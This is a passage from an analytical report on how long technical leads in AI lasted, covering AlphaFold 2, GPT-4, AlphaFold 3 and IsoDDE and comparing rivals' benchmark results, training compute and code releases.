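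RoseTTAFold took about 10 minutes on a gaming GPU to predict the structure of a protein with fewer than 400 residues, after a database search of about an hour and a half. A more accurate version took an extra hour on 15 processor cores. Between 15 May and 19 June 2021, RoseTTAFold beat every other server in a continuous blind test on 69 proteins of medium or high difficulty. It also helped experimenters solve four crystal structures that they had failed to solve using models from the Protein Data Bank. Biologists could therefore get much of AlphaFold 2's practical benefit before anyone had matched it.

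Both papers appeared on 15 July 2021, and both groups released their programs and weights. AlQuraishi says that DeepMind had planned its release well before Baker's group posted its preprint, though some people took the release as a response to RoseTTAFold.

### OpenFold's retraining

DeepMind's release let outsiders run AlphaFold 2 but not train a new version, because it left out the complete training code and the prepared data. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues supplied both with OpenFold, a project AlQuraishi helped lead. They first described it in November 2022 and published it in a journal in May 2024.

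*OpenProteinSet*, a companion paper on the training data, describes a full training run on 44 A100 GPUs. The OpenFold team tested the resulting model on 90 protein domains (compact sections of a protein that fold separately) from the 2022 contest. OpenFold's mean accuracy score (GDT_TS) was 73.8, and AlphaFold 2's was 74.6. The two programs were about equally accurate, since the 95% confidence intervals extend about five points either way and OpenFold did at least as well on exactly half the domains.

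OpenFold started from random weights but trained partly on AlphaFold 2's predictions. The team found it too expensive to train a first version just to label extra proteins, so it used DeepMind's released weights to predict structures for about 270,000 of them. If it kept DeepMind's proportions, three-quarters of the examples in the main run were these predictions. OpenFold also used experimental structures up to December 2021, including more than three years' worth that AlphaFold 2 hadn't trained on. The run shows that DeepMind's description was good enough to rebuild the network and its training, but it doesn't show how well a team would have done without DeepMind's weights.

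Having their own training code also let Ahdritz and colleagues test how much the amount of data mattered. They trained the network on fewer and less varied experimental structures, in some runs removing nearly all examples of certain common local shapes, such as helices. The network still generalised surprisingly well. A rival that knew what network to train would therefore probably not have been at a great disadvantage with a somewhat smaller collection of structures.

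### The entries of 2022

By CASP15 in 2022, many groups had built improved versions of AlphaFold 2. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 118 groups and found that most of the best had used AlphaFold 2 in some way. The highest-placed group whose method was entirely independent of AlphaFold 2 was Baker's, which came 28th with RoseTTAFold2.

| Entry | Method | Median GDT_TS | Predictions scoring 90 or more |
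|---|---|---|---|
| PEZYFoldings | Improved use of AlphaFold 2 | 89.65 | 49.5% |
| UM-TBM | AlphaFold 2 predictions guiding a simulation | 87.36 | 42.2% |
| ColabFold | A faster public version of AlphaFold 2 | 86.67 | 38.5% |
| Standard AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind's original procedure | 85.88 | 34.9% |
| ESM-single-sequence | A language model trained on protein sequences, without alignments | 77.71 | 20.4% |

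In 2022, standard AlphaFold 2 scored 6.5 points lower than DeepMind's entry had in 2020, partly because the 2022 set contained many difficult proteins, especially ones with few known relatives. Comparing PEZYFoldings' 89.65 directly with DeepMind's 92.4 from 2020 therefore understates how well PEZYFoldings did. It beat the standard program by nearly four points on the same proteins.

The leading groups gained most from better alignments, which didn't require rebuilding AlphaFold 2. They searched more databases, tried several alignments for each protein and chose among the resulting predictions. For one aphid protein with no relatives in the main databases, a few groups made good predictions after apparently finding related sequences in the supplementary files of a paper or in databases that others hadn't searched.

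RoseTTAFold2's placing doesn't show whether Baker's group had matched the original AlphaFold 2. Many of the 27 groups above it used improved versions of AlphaFold 2, so a program could equal DeepMind's 2020 system and still finish behind them. By then, Baker's group had had more than a year to study DeepMind's full paper.

### How long the lead lasted

AlphaFold 2 had a hidden lead of at least four months. DeepMind submitted its CASP14 predictions between May and July 2020, and the public learned of the result on 30 November. The time after the announcement depends on what counts as a match:

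| Event | Time after the announcement | Was it a match? |
|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold's paper and release, July 2021 | 7½ months | No, it was less accurate |
| AlphaFold 2's own release, July 2021 | 7½ months | No, but anyone could now run the original |
| Improved entries at CASP15, 2022 | 1½ to 2 years | Yes, but they were built on AlphaFold 2 |
| OpenFold, November 2022 | About 2 years | Yes, but it learned partly from AlphaFold 2's predictions |

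Biologists waited seven and a half months for accurate predictions, until DeepMind gave the program away. It took about two years for another organisation to be able to train an equally good network. The table doesn't show when a rival would have caught up without DeepMind's help, so by that measure the lead is censored.

DeepMind's release of AlphaFold 2 removed most of the reasons for other groups to keep trying to match it. Groups that wanted better predictions could download it and improve its alignments instead of spending years building a system that reached the same level. OpenFold's developers rebuilt it because they wanted a version they could retrain and study. When DeepMind initially withheld the code for AlphaFold 3, the successor it announced in 2024, several groups built their own versions.

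AlQuraishi guessed in July 2021 that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six more years to reach AlphaFold 2's level on their own. He had earlier said ten years, and a friend of his had said two. He warned against judging academics' pace by RoseTTAFold, because Baker's group had heard DeepMind's talk. He thought it fairer to judge by the group's progress between 2018 and 2020, though even that owed much to AlphaFold 1.

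His estimate covers only academic researchers. A company might have been faster, since Facebook already had part of the method and could easily have paid for the training. The wait would probably also have been shorter than five years if DeepMind had given the same talk but never released the program, because Baker's group made so much progress in a few months from only the outline.

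## GPT-4's year ahead of its rivals

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI kept almost everything about the model secret, including its size, whereas DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's method and given the program away. Nearly a year passed before another company released a model that was as good overall.

### GPT-4's margin at launch

Like GPT-3, GPT-4 predicts the next token of a text, though it also accepts images. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares its benchmark scores with those of GPT-3.5 and of the best language model from any other organisation:

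| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 86.4% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 95.3% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 87.5% | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 92.0% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 67.0% | 48.1% | 26.2% |

GPT-4's mathematics score is probably inflated, because OpenAI included some of that benchmark's practice problems in the training data. Systems tuned for a single test came closer to GPT-4's scores than the other general models did, and one of them beat GPT-4 at reading comprehension.

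Rivals had roughly caught up with GPT-3.5 on every test here except programming, so they were about one generation behind. Four of the five rival scores came from Google's PaLM or models built on it. GPT-4's margin varied a lot. It made fewer than half as many errors as the best rival on MMLU, but led by only 2.4 points on the pronoun test.

### The first challengers

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and opened it to paying users in February 2024. Anthropic, another American AI company, announced Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024.

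Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, above GPT-4's 86.4%, but it had let the model work through each question 32 times before settling on an answer. When Google used OpenAI's method, which shows the model five sample questions first, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. Claude 3 Opus later scored 86.8% by that method. GPT-4's lead on MMLU therefore lasted less than nine months by Google's method, or almost twelve by OpenAI's.

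Users began to rate a rival above GPT-4 at about the same time. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote each one. Claude 3 Opus took first place there in late March 2024, narrowly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4.

### How Epoch combines the benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

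expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope *α* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 10 points below should score 27%. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a low slope, because scores on it rise gradually as models improve.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the first, and model B scores 50% on the second. Model C scores 50% on the first and 73% on the second. The first benchmark's difficulty must equal C's capability, which puts A 10 points above C. The second benchmark's difficulty must be 10 points below C's capability, which puts B 10 points below C. A is therefore 20 points ahead of B.

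Real scores never fit exactly, so Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* models scores as varying around their expected values according to a beta distribution, which stays between 0% and 100%. The standard deviation is σ when the expected score is 50% and shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. For example, if σ is 5 percentage points, the standard deviation is 3 points at an expected score of 90%.

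The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a gap of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

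*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities. A model that is much better than a rival at programming but worse at general knowledge may get the same ECI, even though a programmer would consider it far ahead.

### How firm the date is

In 2026 Epoch AI used the index to measure how long each model had ranked first. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, and the median lead since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks. Epoch dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, the date in its version name. Anthropic announced the model four days later, and counting to that date makes GPT-4's lead 356 days.

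The two models' scores are very close:

| Model | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 121.4–133.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 | 124.5–131.9 |

Claude 3 Opus's whole interval lies inside GPT-4's. If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the chance that Claude 3 Opus was really the better model is only about 60%. The one-point difference is also small in practice, since at five points per doubling it corresponds to tasks about 15% longer.

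GPT-4's interval is wide partly because few people ran newer benchmarks on the original March 2023 version. When Epoch AI compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, it couldn't find that version's results on three of the tests, so it used results from later versions instead. The June 2023 version has an ECI of only 121.7. The difference between the March and June versions is about four times the difference between the March version and Claude 3 Opus.

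The date of the first match therefore depends on GPT-4's true score. If the rivals' scores are correct, the possibilities are:

| GPT-4's true ECI | First rival to reach it | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 121.4 (bottom of its interval) | Claude 3 Opus, early 2024 | Almost 12 months |
| 125.8 (best estimate) | Claude 3 Opus, early 2024 | Almost 12 months |
| 129 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 15 months |
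| 133.4 (top of its interval) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 19 months |

Lowering GPT-4's score does not make the date of the first match any earlier, because earlier rivals scored too low. Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, scored 119.4, and Mistral Large, a French model released three days before Epoch's date for Claude 3 Opus, scored 120.9. Both models' intervals extend above 121.4, so an earlier match can't be ruled out, but errors in GPT-4's score are more likely to have made its lead look too short than too long.

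Epoch also cautions that it refits the index as new results come in, which slightly changes old scores, and that it counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. The intervals may come from an earlier version of the method, since Epoch's data on leads include them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. *Methodology* gives those two models no uncertainty because they fix the scale.

Anthropic may also have matched the GPT-4 of March 2023 without matching OpenAI's best model of March 2024. Epoch has no score for the first GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, but the April 2024 version scored 127.6, slightly above Claude 3 Opus.

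### Seven months before the release

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Its hidden lead was therefore about seven months, the same as Buck and Anders's estimate. Training ended about 19 months before Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic hasn't said when it finished that model, so the gap between the two completion dates was shorter by an unknown amount.

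OpenAI continued to change the model after August through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training teaches the first model to favour answers the second rates highly. OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false in this training. ChatGPT didn't open to the public until the end of November 2022, so the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched didn't exist in August.

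Most of GPT-4's ability on benchmarks probably came from the first stage of training, before human feedback. OpenAI took the scores in the first table from the model at that stage. It also found that feedback did not change GPT-4's average results on multiple-choice exam questions. If "finished training" means finishing the first stage, OpenAI already had a model in August 2022 that could score about 86% on MMLU.

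OpenAI says it spent six months on safety work before the launch, partly because it worried about starting a race. It asked forecasters how different launch plans would affect the pace of AI development. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less than GPT-3 would both slow it down. The delay suggests that OpenAI thought it was well ahead, since a company that feared rivals would soon match it would have had a strong reason to release sooner.

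### Computing power

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, about 67 times as much as for GPT-3. Few rivals had enough chips for that in 2022. Meta trained OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, that year on a cluster that would have needed about four and a half years to train GPT-4 at the best speed Meta reported.

OpenAI has never confirmed how many chips it used to train GPT-4. *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a page by the software vendor Klu, presents leaked figures as facts: about 25,000 A100 GPUs running for 90 to 100 days, 13 trillion tokens of training data and 1.8 trillion weights. It describes GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its weights for each token.

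These figures are at least consistent with each other. At full speed, 25,000 A100s would do 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days, so Epoch's total implies that they ran at about a third of their top speed. That fraction is between Cottier's figures for GPT-3 and OPT-175B. If training takes six operations per weight per token, the same total implies that GPT-4 used about 270 billion of its weights, or 15%, for each token. But Epoch's estimate may depend on the leaks, in which case the agreement doesn't help confirm the figures.

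Rivals had used much less compute by mid-2023. Epoch's estimate for Claude 2, which it labels speculative, is 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-4's. Then four developers reached GPT-4's scale within eight weeks of one another:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 130.0 |
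| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 24 July 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 127.5 |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 13 August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 130.8 |

Epoch has no compute estimate for Claude 3 Opus or Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Anthropic and Google may have reached this scale sooner. All four models in the table scored higher than the original GPT-4. The four companies reached this scale at about the same time, as one would expect if they had all been waiting for chips. The ECI for Grok-2 is from its December version, so xAI may have matched GPT-4 somewhat later than August.

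### What OpenAI stopped publishing

Rivals had known GPT-3's design from the start. For GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed only that the model was a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-3, and that it was trained on public and licensed data and refined with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety.

Other companies also became more secretive, with Meta the main exception. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that some leading companies had told researchers to stop publishing altogether. Anthropic still published its safety research but held back findings that would make models more capable, and Google said little about how Gemini worked. When Albergotti asked the head of a major AI company about publishing its discoveries, the executive looked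 at him as if he "was crazy".

The technical report does describe one capability that rivals would have wanted. A company can't afford to try many settings on a model as large as GPT-4, so OpenAI built training software that behaved predictably at different sizes. It trained small models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted their losses to the formula

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

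where *C* is here the training compute, *c* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and *b* is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. Suppose that this remaining part is 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64 in three small runs, each with a hundred times the compute of the one before. Two more hundredfold steps should reduce it to about 0.41. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, and says the final loss was very close to it.

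OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write programs, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

Rivals already knew the general approach from measurements OpenAI published in January 2020, but they didn't have the software that made a huge training run perform as forecast. A company without it would risk spending far more than OpenAI on failed runs, though outsiders can't say how much this delayed rivals.

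Within three months of GPT-4's announcement, outsiders had imitated its ability to interpret images but had not matched its performance. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), notes from a tutorial given that June, reports that free prototypes such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 could already reproduce some of OpenAI's published examples. On harder images, they remained far behind GPT-4.

### Experience, feedback and a late start

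OpenAI had been training very large language models for longer than most rivals, and had probably finished GPT-3 almost three years before GPT-4. Engineers can take such experience with them when they change jobs, and OpenAI listed the passing of unwritten knowledge between scientists as one thing that could speed up AI development. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, including Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic was the first company to pass GPT-4 on Epoch's index, so the time it took is a poor guide to how long a team without that experience would have needed.

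Feedback from users explains less of GPT-4's lead on benchmarks, because it changed the model's exam results very little. It did more to make the answers trustworthy. The launched model scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal test of factual accuracy. OpenAI could collect this feedback on a large scale because it already had a popular product.

Rivals also saw from ChatGPT that such a product could succeed. Albergotti writes that it "turbocharged the race" to sell advanced AI. OpenAI had finished the main training of GPT-4 three months before ChatGPT's release. Any company that committed serious money only after seeing ChatGPT, and matched GPT-4 by early March 2024, took at most about 15 months to do so. That is close to the 14 or 15 months between GPT-3's announcement and the first competing service. There is little public evidence of when each rival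 increased its spending, so a late start could explain a few months of GPT-4's lead or most of it.

### A secret or resources

Meta passed GPT-4 with Llama 3.1-405B, an ordinary dense network like GPT-3, so it did not copy the mixture-of-experts design that the leaks describe. If GPT-4 had depended on one secret idea, rivals would have needed to discover or obtain it. The leaks are a possible source, and the timing fits, since the alleged details were circulating by mid-2023.

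Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, so it was also an open match for GPT-4. It came about 16 months after GPT-4, whereas outsiders had waited 23 to 26 months for an open equivalent of GPT-3. The wait was shorter for GPT-4 even though OpenAI had kept its design secret. Companies were spending much more by 2023, so secrecy may still have had an effect, but money and motivation evidently mattered more.

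Resources other than compute also mattered. In June 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2-72B, which scored 125.4, less than half a point below GPT-4. Epoch estimates that it took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventh of GPT-4's total and slightly less than its estimate for Claude 2. With similar compute, Alibaba's model scored six points higher than Anthropic's had eleven months earlier. Better data and training methods can explain the improvement, possibly with some help from distillation.

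By April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek could train a model that scored 149.7, about 24 points above GPT-4, with less than half of GPT-4's compute. In 2022 and 2023, before anyone had published methods that efficient, a rival needed a very large cluster to reach GPT-4's level. OpenAI had such a cluster and the experience to use it before other companies decided to spend as much.

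## AlphaFold 3 and the effect of withholding code

On 8 May 2024, Google DeepMind published a detailed description of AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* but did not release the code or weights. It had released AlphaFold 2's code with the paper in 2021, and most groups then improved that code instead of writing their own. This time, several groups set out to reproduce AlphaFold 3 themselves. One claimed to have equalled it on an important test within four months, but outside tests suggest that a full match took about two years.

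### What AlphaFold 3 added

AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include many drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company it had spun off.

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, describe two main changes to the network. The first part still has 48 blocks that update a table of residue pairs, but it does much less with the alignment of related proteins. The second part, which turns the table into a structure, is new and uses diffusion. In training, the program takes a known structure and shifts every atom at random:

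noisy position = true position + *σ* × random number

The network learns to predict the true positions from the noisy ones. If *σ* is 0.1 Å, the overall shape is still visible, and the network only has to correct details such as bond lengths. If *σ* is 50 Å, almost nothing of the shape is left, and the network has to predict the arrangement of the whole complex. To predict a new structure, AlphaFold 3 starts with randomly placed atoms and removes the noise step by step. Each random start, called a seed, can produce a different structure, so users can run the program many times and keep the prediction it ranks highest.

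AlphaFold 3's diffusion network works on individual atoms, so it can handle any molecule, whereas AlphaFold 2's structure module had rules specific to amino acids. But a diffusion network may produce an orderly structure for a part of a protein that has none. DeepMind reduced this problem by adding predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes, to the training data, because those predictions show unstructured parts as long, loose loops.

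DeepMind tested small molecules on PoseBusters, a set of 428 structures of proteins with a molecule bound to them. A prediction succeeds if, once the protein's binding pocket is lined up with the real one, the molecule's error is below 2 Å. The error is

√((*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / *n*)

where each *d* is one atom's distance from its true position. Four atoms that are off by 1, 1, 2 and 3 Å give an error of 1.94 Å, which just passes.

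AlphaFold 3 did much better than Vina, a standard program for fitting molecules into proteins, even though Vina was given the protein's solved structure and AlphaFold 3 had only its sequence. A rival, David Baker's group, had also had the idea of predicting proteins and other molecules with one network, but the program it developed at the same time, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, did not work nearly as well as AlphaFold 3.

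AlphaFold 3 got the handedness of a molecule wrong in 4.4% of its predictions on the PoseBusters benchmark. It also did not match the best RNA predictions from the 2022 CASP contest, which human experts had helped to make. Some of DeepMind's comparisons used RNA structures that were public as of 1 December 2023, so DeepMind may have had the system working about five months before publishing.

### The protest and the later release

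At first, scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a web server. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, and others wrote to *Nature* in protest. They were disappointed by "the lack of code, or even executables", according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. Wankowicz said that within an hour of publication, researchers were emailing one another to complain that they couldn't test or reproduce the claims.

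DeepMind had said a server struck the right balance between access for researchers and its own commercial interests, according to *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a *Nature* news story reposted by Human Progress. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief seemed to give a different reason for withholding the code, concerns about biosecurity and ethics, according to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece in *ASBMB Today*.

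DeepMind soon promised to release the program within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to apply. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told users of a molecular graphics program that approval took two or three days. Most academics could now run AlphaFold 3, but drug companies still couldn't use it to look for drugs.

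### Five rebuilt programs

| Program | Developer | First release | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Non-commercial |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, an American start-up | September 2024 | Non-commercial at first, later Apache 2.0 |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | By November 2024 | Non-commercial at first, later Apache 2.0 |
| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | November 2024 | MIT |
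| OpenFold3 | The OpenFold project | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 |

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences both allow commercial use. *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* (Voss, 2026) gives the date for OpenFold3. HelixFold3, Chai-1 and Protenix came out before DeepMind released its code, and Boltz-1 came out less than a week after, so their developers must have worked mainly from the paper.

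Baidu and the Boltz-1 team said their programs were about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 succeeded on 77% of PoseBusters, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. PoseBusters has 428 structures, so each figure has a standard error of about two points, and the two programs performed about equally well. But PoseBusters includes proteins similar to ones in the training data, and a program can do well on those without being good at unfamiliar ones.

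A benchmark called Runs N' Poses addresses this by grouping its test cases by their similarity to the training data. An apparent copy of the *OF3p2 technical report*, which covers a later preview of OpenFold3, says this preview performed about as well as a later version of Protenix, but AlphaFold 3 was still the best overall. OpenFold's developers had no reason to overstate a competitor's performance, so this is fairly good evidence that the rebuilt programs hadn't fully caught up on small molecules.

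### Antibodies as a harder test

The rebuilt programs were further behind on antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise a target, called an antigen. An antibody doesn't evolve alongside its antigen over millions of years, so the alignments contain few of the paired changes that show which residues touch.

Researchers score these predictions with DockQ, which measures how accurately a program has placed one protein against another, and count anything above 0.23 as a success. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* found AlphaFold 3 more accurate than Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on complexes the programs had not been trained on. *Confidence Scoring for AI-Predicted Antibody–Antigen Complexes* compared AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's previous program, with Chai-1, Protenix, Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 on 200 new complexes, but did not test AlphaFold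 3. AlphaFold 2 did better than all four newer programs, and Chai-1 came second.

In February 2026, 21 months after AlphaFold 3's announcement, programs modelled on it had only "come close to fully matching its performance", according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Boltz-2 could predict how tightly a potential drug binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 couldn't do.

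By July 2026, three newer open programs seemed to have overtaken AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. In Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, a company that sells access to such programs reports success rates on two tests:

| Program | FoldBench | Elofsson/Fromm |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 47.9% | 60.9% |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1% | 58.2% |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| OpenDDE | 76.1% | 64.5% |

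A version of OpenDDE specialised for antibodies scored 68.2% on the second test, which uses only structures released after the programs' training data ends.

The FoldBench leads of 19 to 28 points are too large to be chance, since the test has 172 antibody–antigen interfaces. But Tamarind took AlphaFold 3's score from earlier work instead of running it again, which makes the comparison less reliable because a program's score depends on how many attempts it gets. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's antibody predictions kept improving up to 1,000 seeds. On the second test, the leads are only four to seven points, and Protenix-v2 is behind. If that test is about as large as FoldBench, these differences could easily be chance.

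AlphaFold 3's lead therefore lasted about four months on the PoseBusters benchmark, if Chai Discovery's figure is accurate, and about 26 months on antibodies.

### What the server made possible

AlphaFold 3 came out during CASP16, the 2024 edition of the protein-prediction contest that AlphaFold 2 had won in 2020. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* says that many groups used AlphaFold 3 effectively. The code hadn't been released yet, so they must have relied on DeepMind's web server.

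According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, the top groups in the contest significantly outperformed the standard predictions of AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3 on protein complexes. They improved the sequence alignments, sometimes entered only part of a protein's sequence, and chose from very large numbers of predictions. The best groups at the previous contest had improved on AlphaFold 2 in much the same way. Withholding the code hardly affected competitors who only wanted better predictions, but it stopped others from retraining AlphaFold 3 or using it commercially.

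### Why the first copies came quickly

DeepMind's supplement to the AlphaFold 3 paper saved rivals a lot of guesswork because it contains pseudocode, network diagrams and tables of training settings. OpenAI had provided none of these for GPT-4.

Much of the software that rivals needed already existed. DeepMind had barely changed the part of the network that updates the pair table, so rivals could adapt code from AlphaFold 2 or from OpenFold's first retraining of it. Abramson and colleagues call their diffusion method "relatively standard", and they had already found that AlphaFold 2 lost little accuracy without most of its complicated structure module. The experimental structures used for training were public, and rivals could use AlphaFold-Multimer, also public, to generate the extra predicted structures.

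Rivals also had more experience to draw on. By May 2024, when DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, specialists elsewhere had spent almost three years modifying AlphaFold 2. Nobody outside the company had that experience when it announced AlphaFold 2's win in 2020.

Drug discovery gave companies a reason to pay for the work. Isomorphic Labs has agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds, and it announced in May that it had raised another $2.1 billion (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). AlphaFold 3's licence shut out other drug companies, so there was demand for a similar program that they could use. The licence probably mattered more than the six-month delay, because Boltz-1 and OpenFold3 still came out after academics could get AlphaFold 3.

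Withholding the code therefore seems to have encouraged rivals to build substitutes, though AlphaFold 3 was also easier to match than AlphaFold 2 had been. Rivals already had experience and software from AlphaFold 2, which would have helped them even if DeepMind had released everything immediately.

### A system without a published method

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a successor to AlphaFold 3, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). Its 27-page technical report describes what the system can do but gives little detail about how it works. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the company claims large improvements over AlphaFold 3 in predicting how small molecules and antibodies bind. The company also says that IsoDDE can estimate the strength of binding and find places on a protein where a drug could attach.

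Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose group works on OpenFold, told *Nature* that IsoDDE was an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4". He was most impressed by its reported accuracy on molecules very different from those in its training data, which suggested to him that the company had done "something pretty novel". But he was relying on the company's own results, because outsiders can't run the system.

Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, called the models "profoundly different" from other efforts and said the company had no plans to reveal how they work. Rivals can't tell how much of the improvement comes from new methods and how much from data. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to obtain drug companies' private structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his own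 team was still making gains with public data.

Five months later, Aureka AI, the developer of OpenDDE, became the first to claim a match. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) says that OpenDDE reaches "IsoDDE-level" accuracy, but later describes it as narrowing the gap and refers to the remaining gap. At best, OpenDDE matched part of IsoDDE, because it is mainly a structure predictor and its developers list binding strength as a future addition.

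OpenDDE shows how far rivals could get without Isomorphic's method. Aureka made the main part of AlphaFold 3's network three times as wide, so that part needed about nine times as much computation, and trained it on up to 400 GPUs. On 164 recent antibody complexes, OpenDDE succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a 2026 version of Protenix, 25.0% for Boltz-1, 21.9% for OpenFold3 and 16.7% for Chai-1. Its score would have been 80.1% if it had always selected the best of its own predictions, so much of the remaining difficulty is in selecting the right one. These are Aureka's own figures. Tamarind's tests support the claim that OpenDDE is good at antibodies, but they don't include IsoDDE.

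In November 2026 another company, Geodesic Intelligence, claimed that its NovaAtom-Lite scored 79% on antibody complexes, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3, according to DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ*. This comparison is also with the older program.

A blind contest could settle the question if Isomorphic entered it. CASP (2026) made antibodies and other immune complexes a separate category at CASP17, calling them a major area of failure for current methods. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) reported on 30 November that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in that category and several others. The team's EnsembleFold system runs several prediction programs and picks the best result. The report, based on information supplied by the centre, doesn't mention an entry by Isomorphic.

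By December 2026, nobody had publicly shown a program that matched IsoDDE across the tasks Isomorphic described. Its lead had apparently lasted ten months, but the true length is unknown because a rival may already have an equal system, and only Isomorphic could run the comparison.

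## Frontier model leads from 2024 to 2026

No language model since GPT-4 has stayed in first place for long. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, presents the figures as a sign that competition has become much fiercer and that each new leader improves on the last by less.

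Seven weeks understates how long rivals needed, though, because a model often loses first place to its own developer's next model.

### Time at the top and time to a match

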